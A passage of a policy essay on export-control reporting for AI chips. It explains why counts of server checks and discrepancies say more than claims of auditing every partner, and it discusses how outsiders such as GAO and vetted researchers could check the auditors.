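The company's public relations staff would probably prefer to leave out the 3,000 unverified servers. The servers contain 24,000 chips, which is more than 30 times the November rule's threshold if the chips are H200s. Some of the servers will have arrived in December and still be in their boxes, so the figure is not evidence that 3,000 servers are in China. But readers can ask about it and compare it with next year's.

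The 85 discrepancies are harder to interpret, because if the company finds 150 next year, it may have more dishonest customers or it may have checked more thoroughly. Readers should compare the number of discrepancies with the number of checks, and shouldn't praise a company for finding none if it tested only 12 servers. Otherwise companies will learn to avoid checks that might produce bad news.

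The report consists of counts, and the company does not have to label its products clean or tainted. If Congress ever makes such reports compulsory, a duty to publish counts would probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to condemn one's own goods, because the court that struck down the conflict-free declaration rejected most of the other challenges to the minerals rule.

### What "100% of partners audited" can mean

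A company could replace the whole table with the statement that it audited 100% of its distributors and resellers. Even if this were true, readers might learn almost nothing about the company's chance of detecting diversion. For example, a partner that should have 500 servers in its warehouse could have sold five to a forbidden buyer and put replicas in their place.

| What the auditor did at the partner | Chance of detecting the diversion |
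|---|---|
| Read consistent but false paperwork | Close to zero |
| Tested 10 servers, with a test that recognises half of all replicas | 5% |
| Tested 10 servers, with a test that recognises every replica | 10% |
| Tested 100 servers, with a test that recognises every replica | 67% |

In all four cases the company can claim 100%, because it counts partners rather than the servers that may be diverted. The claim also leaves out any customer that is not a "partner", such as an end user that received servers from a reseller last month. To estimate the chance of detection, a reader needs to know how many servers the auditor tested, how it chose them and how well the test works.

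### Who checks the auditor

Sellers have good reasons to keep site-level records private. A competitor could use them to approach customers, and a thief could use them to plan a robbery. But if only BIS sees the records, the public has to trust BIS to notice a bad audit, and BIS has already lost track of some of its own inspections.

In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, start assessing the accuracy of the private audits that companies filed under the Dodd-Frank minerals rule. By February 2023 the department had not done so. Outsiders exposed the laundering of Congolese ore by comparing mine output with tags, but only where they could obtain the figures.

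Reporting chip sales by country would allow a similar comparison. If server builders reported 5,000 deliveries to Malaysia and customs records showed 9,000 arrivals, a researcher could ask about the difference without knowing any addresses. In a country with only one or two buyers, the total would reveal their purchases, so sellers should combine such countries into regional figures.

Some checks require the full records. BIS could let GAO, its inspector general and a few vetted researchers examine them under a duty of secrecy and publish their conclusions about each auditor. It could also release the results of individual inspections after two years, without customers' names. By then the seller would have changed its inspection plan, but a researcher could still find an auditor who had visited 200 sites and never reported a missing server.

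Publishing the number of site visits helps diverters a little. A smuggler who reads that the auditor visited 30 of 160 sites knows that a given site had about a 19% chance of a visit that year, and may decide to take the risk. A seller that kept the number secret might deter a few more smugglers, but it could cut its visits to five without anyone outside noticing. The seller should therefore publish the total but keep next year's sites secret, even from its own sales staff.
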